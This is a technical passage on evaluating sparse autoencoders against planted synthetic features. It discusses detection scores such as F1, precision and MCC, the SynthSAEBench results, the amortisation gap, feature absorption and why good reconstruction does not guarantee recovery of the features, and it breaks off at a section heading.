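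Recall can also weight each feature by how often it appears, so that it becomes the share of feature occurrences that involve a recovered feature. The choice of weights can matter more than the choice of threshold. In Korznikov and colleagues' test with very unequal frequencies, the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features. If these were exactly the most common 43%, they would account for about 99% of all feature occurrences. On the same assumption, the other three SAEs, which recovered 7–9% of the features, would have a weighted recall between 50% and 60%. Unweighted recall is the right measure of how much of the planted dictionary an SAE has found, while weighted recall is the right measure of how much of a typical data point it can describe using the planted features.

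## Does the latent fire when its feature is present?

Cosine scores compare directions, so they can't show whether a latent fires on the right inputs. To find out, an experimenter can treat the latent as a detector of its planted feature. The latent scores a hit if it fires when the feature is present, a miss if it stays silent then, and a false alarm if it fires when the feature is absent. Three scores follow from the counts:

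precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

recall = hits / (hits + misses)

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the latent's firings that occur when the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two and is low if either is low.

Accuracy, the share of inputs the latent classifies correctly, is a poor measure when features are rare. Suppose a feature is present on 100 of 10,000 inputs, and a latent fires on 95 of them and on 1% of the other 9,900, which makes 99 false alarms. Its accuracy is 99%, but its precision is 95/194, or 0.49, and its F1 is 0.65. A latent that never fires would also have an accuracy of 99%. To reach a precision of 0.90 with the same recall, the latent would need a false alarm rate of about 0.1% instead of 1%.

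The mix of test inputs matters for the same reason. If half the test inputs contained the feature, the same latent would have a precision of 0.99 and an F1 of 0.97. Chanin used balanced sets like this to audit sparse probing, a benchmark that trains a small classifier on the activations of a few latents. With 16 latents per classifier, accuracy was above 99% for almost every trained SAE, although the SAEs' MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The high accuracy may be partly due to the balanced sets, where false alarms on rare features barely affect the score.

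F1 also has a chance level, which depends on how common the feature is. If a feature is present in a fraction p of inputs, a latent that fires on every input has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). This is 0.02 for a feature present 1% of the time but 0.57 for one present 40% of the time.

### The four-feature example with an encoder

Scoring when latents fire in the four-feature example requires an encoder. Suppose each latent's encoder row equals its decoder direction, with no bias, and each feature appears independently on 10% of inputs, always at strength 1. Then d2 activates at 0.98 when f1 appears alone and at 0.20 when f2 appears alone, while d3 activates at 0.71 when either f2 or f3 appears alone.

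| Latent | Closest feature | Fires on | F1, firing above 0 | F1, firing above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | f1 | f1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| d2 | f1 | f1 or f2 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| d3 | f2 or f3 (tied) | f2 or f3 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| d4 | f4 | f4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean | | | 0.84 | 0.92 |

d2 fires whenever f1 or f2 is present, which is on 19% of inputs, so its recall for f1 is 1 but its precision is only 10/19. Its false alarms are all weak, so a cutoff of 0.3 removes them. No cutoff helps d3, because it responds equally to two features.

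### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also included detection scores in SynthSAEBench, their benchmark with 16,384 planted features. The features' target frequencies follow a power law, from 40% of inputs down to 0.05%. An average input contains about 34 features, and about 25 of them are among the 4,096 most common. Each of these common features is present on an average of 0.6% of inputs, compared with about 0.07% for the rest.

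The hierarchy consists of 128 trees. Each tree has 85 features: a root and three further levels, with four children per parent. Siblings never appear together, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. The trees contain 10,880 features in total, and another 5,504 features are outside them.

To make features correlated, the generator draws correlated random numbers for each input, one per feature. A feature is a candidate to appear when its number exceeds a cutoff chosen to give the right frequency. The generator then removes any candidate whose parent in the hierarchy is absent. It draws each feature's strength from a normal distribution and sets negative strengths to zero. The means run from 5 for the most common feature to 4 for the rarest, and the standard deviations are mostly below 1.

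The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents and trains on 200 million samples, which takes 15 to 20 minutes on one high-end GPU. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five runs for each setting. They matched each latent to the planted feature with the highest absolute cosine similarity to its decoder direction, then scored how well the latent's firing predicted that feature's presence. They counted any activation above zero as firing and averaged the scores over all latents.

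The best F1 was about 0.88, from a Matryoshka SAE, which is trained so that its first latents can reconstruct the input without the rest. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list these averages for two values of L0:

| SAE type | F1 at L0 20 | F1 at L0 25 | MCC at L0 20 | MCC at L0 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| JumpReLU | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| BatchTopK | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
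| Standard L1 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

F1 varied little between runs, with standard deviations below 0.005. The matching pursuit SAE, which reconstructed the data best, was the worst detector.

Raising the number of active latents (L0) from 20 to 25 lowered the F1 of the JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs by 0.09 but slightly raised their MCC. Across all the SAEs, recall rose and precision fell as L0 increased. Much of this follows from the number of features present. An average input contains about 25 of the 4,096 most common features. If each latent tracked a different one of these features, an SAE with 45 active latents would produce at least 20 false alarms, limiting precision to 56%. With 15 active latents, it would miss at least ten features, limiting recall to 60%. These limits apply when all firings are pooled, whereas the benchmark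 scores each latent separately and then averages the scores.

By this count, the best L0 should be about 25, but JumpReLU and BatchTopK did better at 20. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to feature absorption, in which a child's latent takes over part of the parent's direction and the parent's latent does not fire. The SAE can then reconstruct the same input with fewer active latents. In a separate set of 35 SAEs, Chanin found that F1 fell steadily as L0 rose from 15 to 45 for every type except Matryoshka, whose F1 peaked at an L0 between 25 and 30. MCC levelled off or rose gently.

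### Supervised probes

For comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic regression probe, a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples, for each of the 4,096 most common features. The probes averaged 0.980 precision, 0.968 recall and 0.974 F1, so the activations contain enough information to detect these features almost perfectly. The probes' accuracy was 99.98%, but always answering "absent" would be about 99.4% accurate.

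Labels alone don't account for the whole gap between 0.88 and 0.974. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tuned a cutoff for each probe, trying 499 values and keeping the one with the best F1 on a validation sample, whereas every latent had a cutoff of zero. The two averages also cover different features, because each latent is scored on the planted feature closest to it. Tuning a cutoff for each latent would make the comparison fairer, but it could only remove false positives, because a latent with zero activation doesn't count as firing at any cutoff.

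Later work on the same benchmark closed the gap. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (Chanin, 2026) describes an AI agent that proposed and tested changes to the Matryoshka SAE. With occasional hints from Chanin, it raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. One reader reported an F1 of 0.989 from a method that switches off any active latent the reconstruction doesn't need, which removed about a third of the active latents. An SAE can therefore score higher than the probes. A linear probe judges each feature separately, while this method takes the other active latents into account.

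Chanin suspects that many of these gains come from over-tuning to one synthetic model, and his early results on language models were mixed. Still, the gains show that SAEs can score above 0.88, which was the limit of the five original designs and training recipes.

He also trained a decoder with 4,096 latents on the true feature activations, which made detection perfect by construction. Its MCC was still only about 0.87. The likely reason is the blending that *Feature Hedging* describes, in which the decoder can reduce its error by mixing features that have no latent into the directions of its existing latents.

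### Which feature to score a latent on

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair latents with features by decoder cosine. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin describes the same F1 as using each latent's "best-correlated" feature, which sounds like pairing by activations. This may just be loose wording, since the "correlation" in MCC also refers to cosines, but the two pairing rules can give very different scores.

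The latent from the earlier example points along f_dog − f_animal and fires exactly when a dog is present. Its cosine is 0.71 with the dog feature and −0.71 with the animal feature, so the two tie in absolute value. Its F1 is 1 when it is paired with the dog feature. If it is paired with the animal feature and a quarter of the animals are dogs, its precision is still 1 but its recall is 0.25, so its F1 is 0.40. Pairing by activations or by signed cosine would choose the dog feature.

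For one of his control SAEs, Chanin shuffled a trained SAE's decoder directions among the latents and left the encoder unchanged. Pairing latents with features by cosine would make F1 fall sharply on this SAE, because nearly every latent would be scored on the wrong feature, while pairing by activations would leave F1 unchanged. F1 with activation pairing therefore tests only the encoder. With cosine pairing it tests the encoder and decoder together, which suits researchers who interpret a latent by its decoder direction.

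Activation pairing also picks the best match for each latent from 16,384 features, which can inflate scores by chance. The experimenter should therefore choose the pairs on one sample and score them on another. Even then, a latent that fires on every input could be paired with the most common feature and get an F1 of about 0.57.

### What the average leaves out

Under either rule, several latents can share a feature, so an SAE with 4,096 copies of one perfect detector would have a mean F1 of 1. The benchmark's uniqueness score would reveal the duplication. Duplicates don't explain the Matryoshka SAE's lead, since its uniqueness at an L0 of 25 was 0.999, compared with 0.83 for matching pursuit.

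Because the average runs over latents, features that the SAE missed don't count. In the four-feature example with a cutoff of 0.3, the mean F1 is 0.92. Deleting d3 raises it to 1.00, although no latent then responds to f2 or f3. Averaging over the planted features instead, with each matched to its best detector, gives the original SAE a score of 0.84. With one-to-one matching, the score drops to 0.70 because either f2 or f3 has to be paired with d2, which fires for f1.

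The choice of average matters even more in SynthSAEBench, where at least three quarters of the features have no latent of their own. Suppose an SAE detects the 4,096 most common features with an F1 of 0.88 and none of the others. Its average F1 over all planted features would be 0.22, but weighting features by frequency would raise it to about 0.65, because the most common 4,096 account for about 74% of appearances. A paper that reports F1 therefore needs to specify which average it used.

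Dead latents, which never fire, have zero recall, and their precision is zero divided by zero, so the metric needs a rule for scoring them. Counting their F1 as zero penalizes an SAE for wasted capacity, while excluding them would give a perfect score to an SAE with 100 perfect detectors and 3,996 dead latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average over all latents and attribute the Matryoshka SAE's drop in performance at low L0 to dead ones. They also found that many of these latents did fire on rare occasions, so the number classed as dead depends on how many inputs the experimenter checks. They used a million, enough for a feature present on 0.05% of inputs to appear about 500 times.

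### Weak firings

Counting every activation above zero as firing treats an activation of 0.01 the same as one of 10. This may be why Chanin's sparse probing results correlated more strongly with MCC than with F1. The probing classifiers learn their own cutoffs, so weak false alarms need not lower their accuracy. When each classifier used a single latent to detect one of the 4,096 most common features, accuracy across the 35 SAEs had a rank correlation of 0.70 with MCC and 0.31 with F1.

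Weak firings also help explain how MCC can rise while F1 falls. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave every feature the same standard deviation of strength and raised it from 0.5 to 10, training all the SAEs at an L0 of 25. As strengths became more variable, MCC rose and F1 fell for every type of SAE.

Their explanation is that very strong firings make a feature's direction easier to learn, while very weak ones are hard to distinguish from interference. F1 counts every miss equally, but the squared error in the training objective is 25 times larger when a feature is missed at strength 25 than at strength 5, so the decoder learns mostly from strong firings.

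We can roughly estimate how many firings become hard to detect if we ignore the hierarchy. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the other active features produce interference of about 0.9 along a given feature's direction, and nearly every firing is well above that. With a standard deviation of 10, the interference is about 2, and roughly one in nine non-zero strengths is below it.

The labels may also account for some of the drop. With a standard deviation of 10, about three in ten strengths are negative and set to zero. The paper defines a feature as present whenever the generator selects it, even if its strength is zero. No detector could catch those cases, so F1 could not exceed about 0.8. Requiring a positive strength would remove this limit, but weak firings would still be a problem. Plotting recall against strength would show how much of the loss comes from firings too weak to matter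 much.

### How strongly the latent fires

A latent can fire on exactly the right inputs and still get the strength wrong. Two scores compare its activation z with the feature's true coefficient c:

correlation = covariance of z and c / (standard deviation of z · standard deviation of c)

coefficient error = average of (c − z)²

If a latent always fires at half the true strength, its F1 and correlation are both 1, but its coefficient error is a quarter of the average of c². Correlation therefore suits comparisons where scale is arbitrary, and O'Neill and colleagues use a correlation of this kind to score encoders. Coefficient error makes sense only after the experimenter has matched latents to features and fixed the scale, usually by giving every decoder direction a length of 1.

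Correlation penalizes weak false alarms much less than F1 does. In the four-feature example with no cutoff, the correlation between a latent's activation and a feature's strength equals the cosine between their directions, because the features are independent and have equal variance. So d2 has a correlation of 0.98 with f1, even though nearly half of its firings are false alarms.

An L1 penalty makes latents fire too weakly. Suppose a latent points exactly along a feature of strength c, and training chooses its activation z to minimise (c − z)² + αz. The best activation is c − α/2, or zero if that is negative. The latent therefore doesn't fire at all when c is below α/2, which lowers recall too.

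Decode Research's *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, the documentation for the benchmark's scoring code, includes a cruder measure called shrinkage. It is the length of the SAE's output divided by the length of its input, so values below 1 suggest that the activations are too weak. But the ratio also falls when the SAE misses features altogether, and latents that fire too strongly can offset others that fire too weakly.

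*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an SAE can get feature strengths badly wrong even when every direction is right and the reconstruction is perfect. In one example, the first of three features has its own axis, and the other two point in opposite directions along a second axis. Their strengths on one input are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The opposite features mostly cancel, so the activation vector is (0.5, 0.2). An SAE whose encoder and decoder both contain the planted directions then produces activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature appears at a fifth of its true strength, the third is missing, and the first has the largest activation although it is the weakest.

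Cui and colleagues also derive how the two kinds of error are related for an SAE like this. If eᵢ = cᵢ − zᵢ is the error in the strength of feature i, then on each input

reconstruction error = Σᵢ eᵢ² + Σ eᵢ eⱼ cos(fᵢ, fⱼ), with the second sum over all i ≠ j

In the example, the errors are 0, 0.8 and 0.8, so the first sum is 1.28. The last two features have a cosine of −1, which makes the second sum −1.28. The reconstruction error is zero because the two mistakes cancel.

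However, no encoder could have avoided them. Strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 produce exactly the same activation vector, so the true strengths can't be recovered from it.

Cui and colleagues conclude that SAEs generally can't recover features unless the features are so sparse that they hardly ever appear together. Their theory leaves out the sparsity penalty, so it supports a narrower claim. They argue that the planted directions minimise the reconstruction error when overlapping features form opposite pairs or regular polygons. That isn't true for three features spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane if the SAE has a fourth latent. Four latents, one in each direction along two perpendicular axes, reconstruct every point exactly, but the three planted directions don't. The theory therefore shows what errors an SAE with the right directions would make, but not that training would find those directions.

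Cui and colleagues tested how well SAEs with 200 latents recovered 200 features that a toy network stored in 20 dimensions. They compared an ordinary SAE with one that gave more weight to errors in the dimensions with the most variance. When many features were active at once, the reweighted SAE had a lower coefficient error, although the two reconstructed the inputs about equally well.

They also fed in the features one at a time and counted how many activated each latent. The count fell as the training data became sparser, which suggests cleaner latents. But because only one feature is present at a time, this test can't detect false alarms caused by several features acting together, or misses caused by features that cancel. Precision and recall on ordinary inputs reflect both kinds of error.

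## Can the decoder be right while the encoder is wrong?

Cosine scores use only the decoder directions, so they stay the same however badly the encoder works. In the four-feature example, d4 points exactly along f4. Suppose its encoder bias is −10. Every feature has strength 1, so the input to d4's ReLU is never above −9, and d4 never fires. MMCS is still 0.854, MCC is still 0.727, and f4 still passes any recovery threshold, but the SAE never detects f4 and leaves it out of every reconstruction. The mean F1 of the latents, which depends on when they fire, falls from 0.84 to 0.59.

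The decoder can be right while the encoder is wrong in ordinary training. A latent that never fires adds nothing to the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error provides no gradient to change it. If the latent had already learned a planted feature when it stopped firing, its decoder direction stays the same and has a cosine similarity of 1 with the feature, even though the encoder no longer detects it.

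### Why encoder rows need not match the features

Scoring the encoder rows by cosine as well would not reliably show whether the encoder is right. The decoder direction has to reproduce the feature, while the encoder row has to respond to that feature and no others. When features overlap, these tasks require different directions, so a good encoder row often doesn't point along its feature.

Take two planted features in a plane with a cosine of 0.6:

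f1 = (1, 0) and f2 = (0.6, 0.8)

If the encoder row for f1 is f1 itself, the latent activates at 0.6 when only f2 is present, a false alarm, and at 1.6 instead of 1 when both are present. A bias of −0.6 stops the false alarm but lowers the activation to 0.4 when f1 appears alone. The row (1, −0.75) gives the correct activation in every case, because its dot product is 1 with f1 and 0 with f2. Its cosine with f1 is only 0.8, so an encoder-cosine score would rank it below the row f1, which causes false alarms.

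A low encoder cosine could therefore mean either that the row is bad or that it cancels interference well. Telling these apart requires running the encoder on data and comparing its activations with the planted coefficients.

### The amortisation gap

In superposition there are more features than dimensions, so an encoder row usually can't cancel all the other features at once. O'Neill and colleagues proved that in this setting, if two or more features can be active together, no encoder that multiplies the input by a matrix and applies a ReLU can return the right strengths for every sparse input, even when the strengths are recoverable in principle.

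The proof is short when strengths are non-negative. Let aᵢⱼ be the dot product of latent i's encoder row with feature j, and ignore the bias for now.

1. When feature i appears alone, latent i must activate at that feature's strength, so aᵢᵢ = 1.
2. When feature j appears alone, latent i must stay silent, so aᵢⱼ can't be positive.
3. When both appear, latent i must still activate at exactly the strength of feature i, so aᵢⱼ can't be negative either. It has to be 0.

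Every encoder row must then be perpendicular to every feature except its own. For N features, the matrix of all the aᵢⱼ would have to be the identity, which has rank N. But the encoder receives the features through only M dimensions, so the rank can't exceed M, which is smaller than N. A bias doesn't help, because it shifts the activation by the same amount at every strength.

An SAE can miss an active feature even when its decoder is correct. Suppose three planted features lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, at most two are active at once, and the encoder and decoder both contain the planted directions, so MMCS and MCC are 1. If f1 has strength 1 and f2 has strength 0.4, the latent for f1 activates at 0.8, but the latent for f2 has a pre-activation of −0.1 and does not activate, so the SAE misses f2 completely. The input still contains enough information to recover both strengths, because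 it lies between f1 and f2, and strengths of 1 and 0.4 are the only way to make it from at most two of the features.

An SAE's encoder is amortised, meaning that it learns one rule during training and applies it to every input in a single step. It can therefore miss coefficients that a method solving for each input separately would find. The amortisation gap is the accuracy the encoder loses compared with finding the best sparse coefficients for each input. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that the usual near-linear encoder is probably too simple to find these coefficients, even with a fixed, known dictionary.

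The theorem concerns exact recovery of every possible sparse input, so it shows that a gap exists but not that it is large. O'Neill and colleagues point out that it doesn't contradict older results about typical inputs. Those results show that a one-step ReLU encoder can identify the active features with high probability if its weights start close to the true dictionary. The theorem also doesn't cover encoders with several layers or repeated steps.

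### Scoring the codes and the dictionary separately

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap between decoder and encoder accuracy by computing MCC twice. The dictionary score compares learned directions with planted ones. The code score compares each latent's activations with each feature's true coefficients over many inputs, then averages the correlations under the best one-to-one matching. Their data had 16 features in 8 dimensions, with exactly three active at a time.

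They compared an SAE with three alternatives. The first used a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network with hidden layers, as its encoder. The second was sparse coding, which has no encoder and optimises the coefficients for each input. The third kept a trained SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with this kind of optimisation.

In the first test, the encoders learned from the true coefficients, so no dictionary was involved. The widest MLP reached a code MCC about 0.1 higher than the SAE's encoder did, and the difference was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. Both had correct targets, so the SAE encoder's lower score must come from its simpler form or from how well it trained.

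They then fixed the decoder at the true dictionary and trained only the encoders. The MLPs again beat the SAE, by nearly 10%, and optimising each input separately did best. Every method used the true dictionary, so they would all have received the same score on decoder cosines.

Finally, each method had to learn both the codes and the dictionary from data. Sparse coding scored more than 10% higher on codes than the other three methods, which had similar scores. On the dictionary, the MLPs and sparse coding both beat the SAE by about 10%. The hybrid had done best when given the true dictionary, but here it had little advantage over the SAE. Better coefficients seem to help much less when the dictionary is wrong.

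The absolute scores are hard to interpret at this size. O'Neill and colleagues describe the coefficients as drawn from a standard normal distribution, so half would be negative, which a ReLU latent can't represent. Even a latent that matched every positive coefficient exactly and output zero otherwise would have a correlation of only 0.73 with its feature. For the dictionary score, random directions already get about 0.6 to 0.7. The comparison between the SAE and the MLPs is safer, because neither can represent negative coefficients.

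### How much of the error comes from the encoder?

A code score can be low because the decoder's directions are wrong, or because the encoder activates the wrong latents even though the directions are right. The most direct way to distinguish these causes is to freeze the trained decoder, solve for the best coefficients on each input, and measure how much the code score improves.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, did this on a larger scale. They planted between 3,072 and 12,288 features in 768 dimensions, with 60 active on average, and trained on a million data points. They matched latents to features by decoder direction and then correlated the activations of each pair. These are some of their results when all features were equally common:

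| SAE type | Planted features | Decoder cosine | Code correlation, SAE's encoder | Code correlation, solved per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.780 | 0.962 |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

In the second row, the decoder is nearly perfect, but the encoder's activations correlate at only 0.78 with the true coefficients. Solving for the coefficients raises the correlation to 0.96, so the dictionary was good enough and most of the error came from the encoder. In the last row, the decoder cosine is barely above the chance level of about 0.14, and solving for the coefficients makes no difference.

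Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* and concluded that the dictionary is the limiting factor. David Klindt co-authored both this paper and the one that proved the amortisation theorem. Solving for each input's code with the true dictionary gave code MCCs of at least 0.95 at every size tested, up to 10,000 features. Doing the same with most of the SAEs' dictionaries gave little or no improvement over the SAE's own encoder, and scores stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4. The SAEs' decoders matched the planted directions poorly, with cosines of only about 0.2 to 0.35 at 5,000 features.

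Although their conclusions differ, both papers found that replacing the encoder helps only if the decoder is good. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found one clear exception to their rule, a TopK SAE trained on 100 planted features, whose decoder had an average cosine of 0.93. Solving for the coefficients with that decoder gave a code MCC of about 0.87, even though only about half of the features the SAE's own encoder activated were present.

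Lack of data may explain some of the poor dictionaries. The main experiments of Barin-Pacela and colleagues used 5,000 training examples with ten active features each. With 5,000 planted features, each appeared only about ten times. In a test with 100 features, the SAEs still did badly when trained on up to 100,000 examples.

A weak encoder may also harm the dictionary during training, because the decoder learns from the coefficients the encoder produces. Choi and colleagues therefore trained a dictionary with no encoder, solving for the coefficients at every step. It recovered both directions and coefficients almost perfectly in all 16 of their synthetic settings, including those where the SAEs failed. Their method also corrects the coefficients for shrinkage and discourages similar directions from being active together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of removing the encoder. In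 their timings for the smallest dictionary on a language model, the method took about nine times as long to train as a ReLU SAE and nearly 60 times as long to run.

### Latents that match a feature but never fire

Bal looked at individual matches instead of averages. For each of the 22 features that his toy network represents well, he took the latent with the highest absolute cosine and measured three things:

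- Fired fraction is the share of inputs containing only that feature on which the latent is active. He used 500 inputs per feature.
- Ablation sets the latent's activation to zero on those inputs and passes the changed reconstruction through the rest of the toy network. The score is the drop in the feature's output divided by the average change in the other outputs.
- Steering forces the latent on when the feature is absent, and compares the rise in the feature's output with the change in the others.

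The better of the two SAEs he audited was a TopK SAE with four active latents per input. All 22 features passed his cosine threshold of 0.90, but the latents matched to two of them never fired, despite cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998. Ablating these latents had no effect because their activations were already zero.

Both cases come from pairs of features that point in opposite directions. Features 1 and 8, the pair from the first section, shared a latent that fired only for feature 1. Features 0 and 5 shared another latent in the same way. The scoring credited each latent with both features in its pair because it ignored the sign of the cosine and let a latent match more than one feature.

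Keeping the sign would remove both errors. The latent's cosine with feature 8 is −0.9997, so it would no longer count as a match. If no other latent points towards feature 8, the number of recovered features correctly falls. If another latent does, it would be matched to feature 8 instead. Bal concludes that the SAE learned a single latent for each shared axis, but his matching keeps only the closest latent by absolute cosine, so there could be a second latent that points the opposite way and is slightly less aligned with the axis.

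One-to-one matching would stop the latent from counting for both features, but it could still match it to the wrong one. The latent's absolute cosine is almost the same with each feature, so the Hungarian algorithm could assign it to feature 8, for which it never fires, and give feature 1 one of the more than 100 leftover latents. Bal deliberately let features share a match so that such collisions would show up in the results.

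He also found that steering worked on these latents. Pushing the shared latent to a negative value raised the output for feature 8 about 310 times as much as it changed the other outputs. This follows almost directly from the geometry, since subtracting feature 1's direction is the same as adding feature 8's. But the SAE's encoder can never produce that negative activation, and he describes such features as steerable but impossible to monitor through the same latent.

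Bal argues that better training can't remove this problem, because the toy network itself stores the features in opposite directions. But an SAE with 128 latents can use a separate latent for each direction. Features 2 and 4 also point in opposite directions, and they caused a silent match only in the worse SAE, so the better SAE evidently had a working match for both.

### The 77% figure

The experiment in Bal's paper doesn't support the abstract's statement that up to 77% of the features that pass the 0.90 threshold in a degraded SAE have a latent that never fires for them.

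The degraded SAE allowed 13 active latents. Bal took the closest latent to each of the 22 features, whatever its cosine, and found that 17 of these matches never fired, which gives the 77%. Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having a cosine above 0.90 (0.92). Across three training runs, SAEs with this setting recovered an average of 11% of the features, or two or three of the 22, so the 17 silent matches could not all have passed the threshold. Many of them were poor matches, which the cosine would already have shown.

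Bal later retrained both SAEs with a procedure designed to give exactly repeatable results. This gives a fairer comparison because it counts only matches above the threshold:

| SAE | Features above 0.90 | Of these, latent never fires |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4 active | 22 of 22 | 2 (9%) |
| TopK, 13 active | 18 of 22 | 3 (17%) |

The SAEs now differ by one silent latent. All five silent matches come from opposite pairs, so keeping the sign would have removed all of them. The supposedly degraded SAE also recovered 18 features, up from two or three, so the two runs can hardly count as measurements of the same failure.

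One borderline case had a different cause. On another operating system, the second SAE had a 19th feature above the threshold, with a cosine of 0.924. Its latent never fired either, because other latents had larger activations and took all 13 places. Neither keeping the sign nor matching one-to-one would catch this, since the latent is the closest one and points in roughly the right direction.

The evidence comes from a single author, one toy network with 22 usable features, and one run of each SAE in the repeatable version. Bal acknowledges the small scale and that he tested features only in isolation. He also tried the audit on a published SAE for the language model GPT-2 small, using 83 hand-written concepts in place of planted features. Only seven passed a looser cosine threshold of 0.5, which is too few to estimate a rate, and one of those had a latent that never fired. The audit proves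 that a latent can have a cosine near 1 with a feature and never detect it, but it doesn't show that this is common when the score keeps the cosine's sign.

### Feature absorption

A latent can also have the right decoder direction and fire for its feature most of the time, but fail to fire in particular cases. *A is for Absorption* (2024) shows this with four planted features and an SAE with four latents. One feature appears only when another is present, as "dog" appears only with "animal". After training, the animal latent's decoder matched the animal feature exactly, but the latent fired only for animals that were not dogs. The dog latent fired for dogs, and its decoder direction combined both features.

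The SAE does this because it makes the description sparser. Suppose the two directions are perpendicular and a dog activates both features equally. A single latent along f_animal + f_dog can then represent both features with less total activation than two separate latents, as the diagonals did in the experiment with colours and shapes. The paper proves that absorption lowers the SAE's loss in this kind of hierarchy. It also reports a similar pattern in SAEs trained on language models, where latents that seemed to detect a word's first letter failed to activate on some words starting with that letter, for no apparent reason.

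When the strengths differ, the absorbed version becomes

c_animal·f_animal + c_dog·f_dog = (c_animal − c_dog)·f_animal + c_dog·(f_animal + f_dog)

If the animal feature is stronger than the dog feature, the animal latent still fires, but too weakly. If the two are equally strong, it does not fire. If the dog feature is stronger, the animal latent's coefficient would have to be negative, so the SAE cannot reproduce the input exactly with these two directions. Absorption can therefore be partial, and it helps most when the two strengths rise and fall together.

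Scoring latents by decoder cosine identifies the wrong latent as faulty. Suppose that a quarter of animals are dogs and that the two features always have equal strength when both are present. The animal latent has a perfect decoder cosine but misses the dogs, so its recall is only 0.75 and its F1 is 0.86. The dog latent fires exactly when a dog is present, yet its decoder cosine with the dog feature is 0.71. An encoder row of f_animal − f_dog would make the animal latent miss dogs, and that row's cosine with the animal feature is also 0.71.

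Solving for the coefficients of each input doesn't fix absorption, because with these decoder directions the sparsest solution leaves the animal latent inactive on dogs. The encoder is doing what the objective rewards. Testing each feature alone, as Bal did, would also miss the problem, because the animal latent fires every time an animal appears without a dog and so has a fired fraction of 100%. It fails to fire only on inputs where animals and dogs appear together.

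## Does good reconstruction show that features were recovered?

Explained variance and L0 can be measured without planted features, so researchers usually compare types of SAE by plotting these two metrics against each other, and prefer the type that explains more variance at the same L0. They reason that if activations are sums of a few features, the dictionary that rebuilds them best from a few directions should contain those features.

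Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem supports inferring recovery from good reconstruction only when the dictionary is the right size and fits the data almost exactly, and as sparsely as the planted one does. An SAE that has too few latents, or can use too few at once, fits the data imperfectly, so the theorem doesn't cover it. For such an SAE, the dictionary with the lowest error can be a wrong one.

### A counterexample with two features

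Let f1 and f2 be perpendicular unit features that always appear at strength 1. On 30% of inputs f1 appears alone, on 30% f2 appears alone, and on 40% both appear. An SAE with no biases has two latents but may use only one per input. Tilt both latents towards each other by an angle t:

d1 = cos t · f1 + sin t · f2

d2 = sin t · f1 + cos t · f2

At t = 0 these are the planted features. The squared error depends on the input:

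- When one feature appears alone, its own latent does best by firing at cos t, which leaves an error of sin² t.
- When both appear, the input has a squared length of 2. Either latent can capture (cos t + sin t)² = 1 + sin 2t of it, which leaves 1 − sin 2t.

The average error is therefore

error = 0.6 sin² t + 0.4 (1 − sin 2t)

Setting the derivative to zero gives tan 2t = 4/3, so the best tilt is 26.6 degrees. This tilt lowers the error from 0.40 to 0.20 and raises explained variance from 0.05 to 0.52, but it also lowers each latent's cosine with its planted feature from 1 to 0.894. The tilt adds some error on inputs with one feature but removes more on inputs with both.

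An uneven tilt reduces the error further. Only one latent is needed for the inputs with both features, so it can tilt by 34.7 degrees while the other stays exactly on its own feature.

| Dictionary | Cosines with f1 and f2 | Error, one latent allowed | Error, two latents allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted features | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Both tilted by 26.6° | 0.89, 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
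| Only d1 tilted, by 34.7° | 0.82, 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

When the SAE can use two latents, the ranking reverses. The planted dictionary then has no error, and its L0 of 1.4 equals the average number of features present. The tilted dictionaries can't reproduce f1 by itself, because they would have to subtract some f2 and activations can't be negative.

The two features in this example are negatively correlated. Each is present on 70% of inputs, and they appear together on 40%, whereas independent features would appear together on 49%. Mixing them still improves reconstruction when the limit is this tight and there are no biases, because they often appear together.

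Too few latents can have the same effect as too few active ones. In the four-feature example, f2 and f3 share the merged latent d3. Suppose again that each feature appears independently on 10% of inputs, and ignore the small part of d2 that points along f2. Exactly one of f2 and f3 is present on 18% of inputs, where d3 leaves an error of 0.5, so the average error is 0.09. Replacing d3 with f2 removes the error for f2 but leaves f3 out, for an average error of 0.10. The merged latent reconstructs slightly better, and its advantage of 0.01 equals the fraction of inputs that contain both f2 and f3. Reconstruction is therefore biased towards this merge, as MMCS is, whereas MCC scores the exact latent higher.

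### Trained SAEs that beat the correct one

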